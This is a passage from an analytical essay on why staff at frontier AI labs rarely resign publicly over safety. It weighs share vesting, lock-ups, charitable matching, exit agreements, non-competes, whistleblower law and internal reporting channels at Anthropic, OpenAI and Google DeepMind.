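Former employees' opinions a year after leaving could be more informative. Staff who approved of Anthropic because of what they saw it do should mostly keep that opinion, while those who approved partly because everyone around them did should change their minds once they have different colleagues. Zarkesh did change his mind, and wrote that he had not appreciated how much his reasoning had been motivated until he left. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on his letter, he had called the company's culture a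 hive mind while he still worked there, and now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. But he is one person, and he spent three months talking to people at rival labs, among others, who have their own biases.

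## Shares and pay as a reason to stay or keep quiet

An employee who no longer believes in a lab's strategy may still earn more each month in shares than in salary, and quitting ends both. People lose their salary when they leave any lab, so salaries do little to explain why the labs differ. Shares are a more likely explanation, because they worked differently at each company and Anthropic's became extremely valuable.

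Shares can lead an employee to delay leaving. They can also keep the employee quiet afterwards, but only if the company can take the shares back or criticism would lower their value.

### What Anthropic's staff lose by leaving

Companies usually promise employees shares that vest, meaning the employees come to own them gradually. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Jacob Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest.

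Suppose an employee has 48,000 shares that vest evenly over four years, or 1,000 a month. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected shareholders, including current and former staff, sell shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK. A month's work earned this employee about $26,000 in shares at that price, and $83,000 at the November listing price of $83. Staying seven months longer instead of quitting in April would have earned the employee another 7,000 shares, worth $581,000 at the listing price. The shares that had vested before April would have risen in value whether the employee stayed or left.

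Anthropic has granted both options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares once certain conditions are met. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of the units required both four years of service and the company's stock market listing. Until November 2026, these units therefore paid nothing, even to people who had served all four years. Companies that use this double condition usually let people who leave keep the units they have already served for, but they get nothing if the units expire before the listing.

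On 30 September 2026, Anthropic staff held options worth $119 billion more than they would cost to exercise, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The unvested $46 billion comes to nearly $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Few people would have held close to the average, because those who joined early received far more options at far lower exercise prices. Options granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Even an administrative job was advertised in May 2024 with shares as "a major component of the total compensation".

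The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested shares. The private-share platform Hill estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million. Reuters could not verify either number. If they are roughly right, several hundred people could have quit without ever needing another salary. Unvested shares would give recent recruits, who had earned little so far, a stronger reason to stay.

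### Selling shares before and after the listing

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no public market and the company usually decides when staff may sell. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 sale in which Anthropic bought back up to 20 per cent of a person's shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. Only people with at least two years' service could take part. The April 2026 sale was much larger, totalling about $4.66 billion.

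Both sales were open to former employees, so leaving did not by itself stop anyone from selling. But someone with 18 months' service in 2025 had a reason to wait before leaving if they expected another sale on the same terms.

Alphabet's shares already trade on the stock market, so Google DeepMind's staff can sell theirs once they vest, except when company rules forbid trading. They still lose any unvested shares if they quit. Axios wrote that the researchers who had left Google over safety did so "presumably after their stock vested", but large technology companies usually grant more shares every year, so even a long-serving employee normally loses some by leaving.

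Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, valuing the whole company at around $1.5 trillion. Employees could not sell everything at once because of a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. The main dates in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* and count from 18 November, when Anthropic set the price.

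| Date | What becomes available for sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 10% of the holdings of staff other than the founders |
| Early 2027, after the annual results | A further 35% |
| After the first-quarter results, by 17 May 2027 at the latest | Up to 3 billion shares across all groups of holders |
| After the third-quarter results, by 18 November 2027 at the latest | The founders' remaining shares |

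After the first two windows, most employees will also need a preset trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date. Many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. A financial adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that companies normally impose this only on senior managers, according to Mint.

The lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones. Staying does not end it sooner, so it gives nobody a direct reason to stay. Someone who wants cash before giving up a salary might still stay until they can sell. The lock-up matters more for what people say after leaving, because they remain exposed to the share price for months and cannot sell all their shares before they speak.

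### People who plan to give their shares away

Employees who intend to donate their shares have as much reason to stay as those who want to spend them, and possibly more, because Anthropic adds its own shares to those its employees give to charity. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the company's employees take part. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. Anthropic's job advertisements offered to match donations of up to half of an employee's grant on the older terms and up to a quarter on the newer ones.

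If an early employee with $10 million in unvested shares has pledged half of them, quitting would lose them $5 million that they would have kept and $5 million that they would have given away. Assuming that Anthropic matches only shares that vest, its $15 million contribution would disappear too, so charities would lose $20 million. On the newer terms, with a quarter pledged, charities would lose $5 million.

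TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged value came from employees on the three-to-one terms. These long-serving employees have the most vested wealth and would otherwise be the freest to leave.

Employees who plan to donate their wealth also have a financial reason to stay for longer. A tenth million changes a person's own life much less than the first did, but it can pay for about as much research. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. An employee who is frightened of AI could therefore reason that another year at Anthropic would fund more safety work than they could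 do themselves elsewhere. This argument fails if their own work adds more to the danger than their donation removes, which is hard to measure and tempting to judge in one's own favour.

According to thezvi, employees can vote on special matters, with votes allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If employees lose these votes when they leave, a worried employee who has pledged shares would have another reason to stay.

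KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, the value of any gifts they plan to make depends on the share price.

### Coxon's two sets of shares

Coxon resigned after four months, two months before the first vesting date, and lost his entire grant. If the grant vested evenly over four years, the first instalment would have been an eighth of it. He made his announcement ten weeks before the listing and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

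He kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, which investors valued at $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Standard (2026). He has not disclosed how many he has. They may have made it easier for him to give up the Anthropic grant, but they also gave him something to lose when he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

On 9 November, in a public conversation at Stanford, the political scientist Reich asked Coxon why he did not give those shares up. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his answer. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and said he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. People ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he committed to giving the shares' full value to unnamed AI safety organisations. He made this pledge two months after resigning, so it is not evidence of what he was willing to sacrifice in September. The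 Anthropic grant he forfeited is better evidence, although nobody outside knows its size.

### What criticism costs a shareholder

A former employee may keep quiet to protect vested shares if the company can cancel them, as OpenAI once threatened to do. Otherwise, the only financial reason to keep quiet is that criticism could lower the share price, and one person's criticism has little effect on it.

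Take a former employee who has $20 million in Anthropic shares and is considering a critical post. If the post lowers the share price by 0.1 per cent, it costs them

$20,000,000 × 0.001 = $20,000

To lose $1 million, someone with a $20 million holding would have to lower the share price by 5 per cent, wiping $75 billion off the listing valuation. Ordinary trading moves the price by much more than 0.1 per cent. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17.1 per cent above the issue price on their first day and fell by as much as 10 per cent before the market opened the next morning. The first-day rise added $3.4 million to a $20 million holding.

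Even Coxon's announcement, which drew more than 115 million views on X according to Axios, had no clear effect on Anthropic's value. The next day, Nolan reported that the listing could value the company at close to $2 trillion, and by mid-October some investors were discussing $1.5 trillion. But bankers had already mentioned $1.5 trillion before Coxon resigned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed during the summer, and investors would have cared about that more than the resignation.

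The loss to other people is larger. A fall of 0.1 per cent would take about $120 million from the gains on employees' options and $76 million from the donations TechCrunch estimated. A critic who feels loyal to former colleagues, or to the causes they support, might hesitate more over those sums than over $20,000. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone would presumably accept the loss if they thought a public warning would help.

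Before the listing, speaking out also carried a small risk of a much larger loss. The stock units paid nothing without a listing, so a revelation serious enough to stop it would have cost their owners far more than 0.1 per cent. Few leavers could have expected to stop it by themselves.

### Comparing labs and years

Employees at OpenAI also had valuable private shares, yet Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders all publicly raised safety concerns in 2024 after resigning. At the time, OpenAI's exit terms gave its staff more reason to fear losing their vested shares than people at Anthropic are known to have had. Shares alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI had more public safety resignations.

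Opportunities to sell shares seem to explain little of the difference in public resignations between companies. Asianet Newsable, relaying The Information, reports that Anthropic's share sales for staff ran to billions of dollars while it was private but were smaller than OpenAI's. That fits with Anthropic having fewer public resignations than OpenAI, since people who have already sold some shares can better afford to quit and have less to lose if the price falls. But Google DeepMind's staff could sell vested shares on the open market, and one researcher's criticism would barely move the price of a company as large as Alphabet. If these factors mattered much, Google DeepMind should have had the most public resignations of the three, but its only case before September 2026 was that of Alex Turner, who objected to military use.

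The timing at Anthropic fits even less well with the idea that shares were the main restraint. Investors valued the company at less than $20 billion in 2024 and $965 billion by May 2026. If shares had been the main restraint, public resignations should have been most common in the early years and rarest just before the listing. Instead, Anthropic had no clear case in the early years, and Joe Benton, Shaya Zarkesh and Coxon all left within about three months of the listing, when leaving early cost the most. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024, so on an even four-year vesting schedule he would have forfeited more than half of his first grant.

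Fear of AI had also grown by then. Some employees may have been about as worried as Benton or Zarkesh but decided that they could not afford to leave, or that they could do more good with the money. The three resignations show that the shares did not keep everyone from leaving, but not how many others would have left if the shares had been worth less.

### What should happen in 2027

If unvested shares were keeping worried people at Anthropic, departures should rise after large vesting dates. The largest was probably the listing, when stock units vested together for owners who had already served the required time. If people who had already left were keeping quiet to protect the share price, more of them should speak publicly as the lock-up ends, particularly after the annual results and again in spring 2027.

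A rise in departures alone would be weak evidence for this explanation, because people who have just become rich also leave to rest, travel or start companies. A rise in the proportion of leavers who give a safety reason would be stronger evidence. If departures did not rise, the explanation could still be right, because many employees will have unvested shares well into 2028. On 30 June Anthropic still had $23.7 billion in stock-unit costs to record, over an average of about 2.1 years, and it can grant employees more shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the company's listing documents include the loss of key staff among the risks to investors.

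By the start of December the only sign was ambiguous. Zarkesh published his letter a week after the listing, so he may have waited for it. But he had left about three months earlier, and the lock-up would still have covered most of any shares he owned, so he evidently did not wait until he could sell them all. The release after the annual results will let employees sell three and a half times as much as they could on the first day, so it will be a better test.

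## Contract terms that restrain people who leave

A frontier lab's contracts can stop former employees from criticising it, revealing what they saw there or joining a rival. Employees accept some of these terms when they join and first see others when they leave, often in a severance agreement that offers money in return for accepting them. OpenAI had the harshest terms that have become public but also the largest number of public critics, so contracts don't explain well why Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few. Contracts did affect when people spoke and how much they could say.

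### OpenAI's exit agreement

In the week Jan Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to her report, quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the promise existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were likely worth millions of dollars.

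*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the main clauses. The non-disparagement clause covered any "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements", true or false, that someone made to a third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A secrecy clause required the person to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". A liability clause made anyone who broke these promises responsible for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

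The post also described the agreement as a ban on anything that might lower OpenAI's value. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this reading went too far and that the passage only barred people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The writers, who were not lawyers, added a note that he might be right.

The secrecy clause did further harm by hiding from the public that hundreds of former employees were not free to speak, so their silence looked like a lack of complaints. It also kept many current employees from finding out what they would have to sign when they left.

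OpenAI had used some version of the agreement since at least 2017. It was a non-profit at first, so it had no shares to threaten to take away. One person who worked there in 2017 wrote that the threat applied only to people employed after 2019.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He estimated that the shares he expected to give up were at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality promise he made on joining, but he was free to say that he had lost trust in the company's leaders. At least three other former employees, including Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, were also free of the agreement because they had refused it or OpenAI had never offered it to them.

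It is hard to know how much criticism the agreement prevented. A comment under the post, apparently by Beth Barnes of METR, gives the view of someone who had signed. She had assumed the clause could not possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she did not remember the risk of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. But she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Lawyers later told her the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. That would have made little difference to people like her, who held back more because they had promised to than because they feared a lawsuit.

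Another commenter doubted that the agreement changed much for former employees who now worked in government or tested AI models, since people in such jobs avoid criticising individual companies anyway. The commenter still thought it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have used the agreement so widely and aggressively.

### How OpenAI withdrew it

Sam Altman responded to Piper's report within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that the situation was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". He said he had not known about the provision. The following week, Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. He may have signed without reading every clause,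 but OpenAI's leaders had at least approved the terms.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo therefore kept the shares he had expected to lose. OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Under a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. One participant in the online debate strongly guessed that this exception covered only the group that had left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of others. If so, Anthropic's founders could have been among the few former employees still contractually barred from criticising OpenAI.

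OpenAI told some former employees by email that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. It emailed others to release them from their promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff, but did not mention their promise of secrecy. One recipient wanted to announce the release but realised that this would reveal the agreement, so they asked the company for permission. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

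This confusion may be one reason so few people had publicly reported a release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries* appeared. To get around the secrecy, the post suggested that former employees who were free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable as more people did it. The idea came from companies that publish a notice saying they have received no secret government order for user data, and remove the notice if they receive one.

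William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, while the agreement was still in force, and compared the company to the Titanic only after OpenAI withdrew the agreement. This timing is consistent with the contract having delayed him, though he may have had other reasons to wait. If it did delay him, one of OpenAI's three clear cases before September 2026 became public partly because journalists had exposed the contract.

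### The dispute over Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used a similar clause. Oliver Habryka runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Around the end of June 2024, he said he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise. He knew of no threat to shares that people already owned, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

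One current employee replied that they had reread their contract and found no such restriction, but OpenAI's staff had also seen none until they left. Ivan Vendrov's reply was more informative because he had already left. He resigned from Anthropic in 2023, and the company offered him neither such an agreement nor money to sign one.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed part of the allegation. By default, the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but it had never tied them to vested shares. He wrote that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. People who had already signed the terms were free to say that they had, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who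 raised concerns about safety.

Anthropic made the change on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo, which suggests that OpenAI's scandal prompted it. Critics asked why Anthropic had waited to announce the change until Habryka made his accusation.

They also objected to McCandlish's wording. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka said the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and banned any mention of the clause, and he asked whether the statement was a straightforward lie. McCandlish answered that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one.

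Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022 with a cash payment and no shares. He published the two relevant clauses of his agreement, one of which unambiguously required both sides to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

Apart from the secrecy, Nanda's agreement was much milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who explained it to him and negotiated some changes. The agreement allowed him to report crimes to the police and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblower law. He could have refused both the money and the agreement, and he wrote that in hindsight he had undervalued his freedom to speak. When he asked in 2024, Anthropic released him from both clauses entirely, not just on safety matters.

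Nanda mostly used this freedom to praise the company. He thought it probably meant well and said he would consider going back. His biggest criticism was that Anthropic was too willing to push the capabilities frontier and worsen the race between labs, and that it had not explained its position on this clearly enough. Jacob Coxon made a related complaint when he resigned in 2026. Nanda did not say he had left for this reason, so his departure is not another public safety resignation, but the clause had kept a relevant criticism out of public view for two years. He was still bound by it when he signed the June 2024 open letter asking AI companies not to prohibit such criticism.

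McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements like Nanda's. The company would therefore still not criticise the former employee, but it would no longer use the employee's promise not to criticise Anthropic to stop them raising safety concerns. McCandlish did not release people from the rest of that promise, and Nanda wrote after his own release that Anthropic's position on other employees was still unclear. By contrast, OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements left the former employee's entire promise in force.

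Some participants defended the old terms as ordinary. The founder of a start-up had received templates for severance letters from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. He argued that dismissals are often messy and that a company may be unable to give its side without creating legal risks. An employee who refuses to sign such a letter usually loses only weeks or months of extra salary, whereas someone who refused at OpenAI could lose years of pay that they had already earned in shares.

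Ordinary companies use such clauses too, so this one may have got into Anthropic's agreements without anyone intending to suppress warnings. But it silences people just as effectively whether a lawyer copied it from a template or a chief executive asked for it.

### What Anthropic has promised since

In October 2024 Anthropic added its new position to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its published rules on the safeguards that more capable models need. It promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could "impede or discourage" current or former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not bar people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists.

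Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, but a later edition repeats the promise about employee agreements word for word.

The promise has limits. Anthropic can still pay someone not to criticise the company on subjects other than safety, and a former employee may not be sure whether a complaint about the company's lobbying, or about a manager who ignored warnings, counts as a safety concern. The board can also change the policy, although Anthropic has to publish any change by the day it takes effect. Most importantly, the promise does not cover confidentiality.

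### Confidentiality

Confidentiality terms apply to far more people than severance terms do. Employees normally accept them when they start work, without extra payment, and remain bound after they leave, often indefinitely. The terms forbid them to reveal non-public information, which at a frontier lab can include test results, plans for new models and internal arguments about risk.

In her comment on OpenAI's agreement, Barnes ranked confidentiality first among the forces that discourage researchers from criticising labs. A non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction only when the criticism is based on public information, since confidentiality already covers most of what a person saw inside. She ranked the labs' informal power second. A lab may, for instance, become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. The third was many researchers'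 wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement can still say that they resigned because of AI risk, since that is a fact about their own motives, and a public safety resignation requires nothing more. But they cannot support the statement with confidential evidence. Mrinank Sharma, for example, could not share the internal documents that might have made his letter less vague. Confidentiality can also reduce the number of people who speak, because someone who expects readers to dismiss a statement without details may decide not to make one.

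Contract terms may also affect whom departing employees blame. Anyone can use newspaper reports to support the claim that companies are racing, but showing that an employer ignored a particular test result requires a document or an inside account. This may be part of why Joe Benton, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai described an industry-wide problem in September 2026, though they may simply have believed that the problem was industry-wide.

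Confidentiality terms still let people who leave criticize a lab publicly, and a few have said a good deal. Leike described his team's shortage of computing power, and Alex Turner described his attempts to stop Google DeepMind's military contract. Neither revealed technical secrets. A lab that sued a former employee over such a statement would draw far more attention to it, and Barnes thought that suing over reasonable safety criticism would be entirely against OpenAI's interests. Confidentiality therefore probably most restrains people who are cautious or conscientious, and those whose concerns depend on technical details.

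### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's best-known exit terms restrict where people can work after they leave. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of its staff in Britain had six- or twelve-month non-compete clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) says the clauses applied especially to people on important projects such as the Gemini models, and that some senior researchers had to spend a year on paid garden leave. A former employee suggested that other employers wouldn't wait that long, asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

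The complaints had become public the month before, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from the lab contacted him in despair every week to ask how to escape. He urged people at the lab not to sign such contracts. De Freitas was not neutral, since he ran AI work at a competitor and some of these people were asking him for jobs. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

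The terms affect Britain in particular because non-competes are legal there if a court considers them reasonable. They are unenforceable in California, which in 2023 extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. According to TechRepublic, some researchers in Britain were considering a move to California to get around their non-competes.

Garden leave can delay public criticism of the lab, even though a non-compete does not forbid it, because the person usually remains an employee until the leave ends. They still receive a salary and owe the employer loyalty, so a public attack could cost them their remaining pay. A researcher who began a year's garden leave in January 2026 might say nothing until January 2027, and a count of departures made during that year would include them as a quiet exit.

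In other ways, these terms should make public resignations more likely. Someone who is worried about Google DeepMind's conduct but cannot move to Anthropic for a year loses the quietest way to act on that worry. A non-profit such as METR may be able to hire them sooner because it does not compete with Google. Paid leave also reduces the income lost by quitting without another job to go to.

Engels and Chughtai both spoke within a few months of leaving, so they do not seem to have waited out a year of paid leave. Their contracts may not have required paid leave, or may have required only a short period.

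Much less is known about other terms at Google. No severance agreement between Google DeepMind and a departing safety researcher appears to have become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lab has paid departing staff to stay silent, as Anthropic once did. One former OpenAI employee who had also worked for Alphabet mentioned a time-limited ban on recruiting Alphabet's staff and called this "way more normal" than OpenAI's terms, but that is only one person's contract. Turner and Robert O'Callahan both openly criticised the lab's work as or after they left, so Google does not prevent every leaver from doing so.

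| Term | Whom it binds | How long | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Employees generally, from the day they join | Often no end date | Revealing non-public information |
| OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, withdrawn in May 2024 | Leavers who signed the exit agreement | Life | Criticism meant to harm the company's reputation |
| Anthropic's non-disparagement clause, changed from June 2024 | People who accepted severance, and some staff outside the US | No end date in Nanda's clause | Disparaging or untrue remarks |
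| Secrecy about the agreement, at OpenAI and in some Anthropic agreements | People who signed the agreement | "Now and forever" at OpenAI | Saying that the agreement exists |
| Google DeepMind's non-compete | Some staff in Britain | Six months to a year | Working for a rival |

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws can override these contracts, but mainly when a person reports to the authorities. The most relevant is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, and from punishing employees who report one. Employees are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A risk is catastrophic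 under the act if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out people like Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, who did not work on safety. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate or act, but not posts on X or newspaper interviews. It is less clear how far the act helps someone who has already left.

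The act requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. Worried employees can therefore act without resigning or going public, which could make public resignations rarer even if just as many people are worried. From 2027 the attorney general is due to publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports, which may give outsiders a first measure of concerns that never reach the press.

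A general California law also protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government, and federal securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the regulator. The securities rules became more useful to Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares, because it must now describe its risks to investors, and a seriously misleading description could be a violation. These laws don't help much if a lab is doing something dangerous but legal and has disclosed it honestly.

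British law protects a wider range of workers. The Employment Rights Act 1996, which Nanda's agreement mentions, covers workers in any role and voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure about a danger to someone's health or safety qualifies, and under strict conditions a worker may even go to the press. But the worker must reasonably believe that the danger has arisen or is likely to arise. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent might struggle to convince a tribunal that it is likely.

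Company rules fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has published a policy that protects staff who report breaches of the RSP, but AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Separate policies cover other misconduct, and Anthropic had not published them at the time of AIWI's review.

Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh mostly expressed opinions about strategy and the race between labs. They did not need a whistleblower law to do that, because opinions based on public facts are not confidential. Protection is weakest for someone who has seen a specific danger inside a lab, does not work on risk and thinks that only the public can force the company to act.

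### How much the contracts explain

Severance terms affect only people who accept severance. Companies usually offer it to employees they dismiss or lay off, but public safety resignations are voluntary. Vendrov resigned and received no severance offer. This was probably common, though McCandlish did not publish how many people had signed, and Nanda's case shows that the agreements were not limited to a few senior executives.

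Few people can have signed a non-disparagement clause when they left Anthropic before the middle of 2024. If Anthropic's headcount grew steadily between the known figures, its staff had worked about 500 staff-years by then. At an attrition rate of 11 per cent a year, about 55 people would have left. Even if a third of them had accepted severance with such a clause, that would be fewer than 20 people. At OpenAI, more than 500 people may have signed a harsher agreement. If both companies had used the same mild terms from the start, the early gap between them in public safety resignations would probably have been wider.

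This explanation fits the period after the change even less well. Between mid-2024 and the end of August 2026, Anthropic's staff worked roughly another 4,400 staff-years, about nine-tenths of the total since its founding. On the same assumption, more than 450 people left in that time. Company policy allowed them to raise safety concerns, but by 31 August 2026 none had clearly and publicly given AI risk as a reason for leaving. Three people then did so within three months, with no known change in the contract terms.

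People who signed the old clauses before 2024 may still have felt bound by them, either because they had not heard that Anthropic would no longer enforce them against safety concerns or because they hesitated to ask the company for a full release. But these people are a small minority of everyone who has left.

Contracts explain more about OpenAI's history. The exit agreement probably kept some former employees quiet until May 2024. Once it became public, they had a grievance they could describe without revealing technical secrets, and the open letter about the right to warn followed less than three weeks later. Anthropic's clause came to light in an exchange on a specialist forum, and the company conceded within days that the clause conflicted with its mission, so former employees had much less to organise around.

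## Objecting from inside and leaving without a statement

Contracts mainly restrain people who have left. Current employees can argue with managers, file a formal report, sign a letter with colleagues or post a warning under their own name, and those who give up on these options can leave without saying why. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind used most of these routes before September 2026, so the small number of public resignations understates how many people objected.

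### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two of its research leaders publicly agreed with him about the danger and kept their jobs. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Samuel Marks added that a catastrophe could come within the next few years. Nolan reports Marks's view that researchers cannot reliably align AI systems and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

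The estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade was Hubinger's, but some outlets attributed it to Coxon. The Indian Express, for example, wrote that Coxon had quit because he believed it. This error makes a senior employee's estimate look like a departing critic's accusation. The number is also less unusual than the headlines suggested. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is still more alarming because it covers only the next ten years.

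Hubinger and Marks disagreed with Coxon more about what to do than about the danger. Anthropic employees can evidently say that AI might kill everyone without resigning. By resigning, Coxon also refused to keep building it and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, which neither of the other two did. We can't tell much from Hubinger's and Marks's posts about whether a junior employee could criticise a particular management decision as freely. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

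### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's rules

Anthropic has a formal channel for staff who think it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to an employee in an online discussion, the person reads a two-page policy and files a report on an outside company's platform, anonymously if they prefer. They receive a password that lets them log in later to answer questions. They can do this from a private device or after leaving the company. The same employee thought Anthropic had good norms for raising safety concerns openly, in which case few people would need the channel.

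According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer. Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer, so the person who investigates a possible breach has a large stake in the company and helps run its research.

Outsiders cannot tell how often staff use the reporting channel. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review it but, as of AIWI's December 2025 review, had shared usage information only informally, during a review of its policy with METR, a non-profit evaluator. ConductAtlas, a site that publishes machine-written analyses of company policies, quotes Anthropic admitting that it had found a small number of gaps in its compliance. Anthropic found these through its own review, so they are not evidence that anyone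 reported them. OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after its scandals that year. Google DeepMind had published either no such policy or only fragments of one.

Employees may have good reason to be wary of internal channels. According to figures AIWI cites from the SEC, the American securities regulator, 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those who suffered documented retaliation. We should partly expect this, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it never learns about. But the figures still give a cautious person a reason to stay silent or find another job.

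Staff can also comment on the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. Under its published rules, the company gathers internal feedback on a draft and sends it with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, normally see the feedback only after that decision. They must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous.

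An objection therefore goes on record and reaches people above the chief executive, but nobody has to act on it. The rules also give many employees the unredacted report, so they can object if the public version leaves out too much. This is a check on what the company tells outsiders, but only if an employee is willing to object.

### Two open letters

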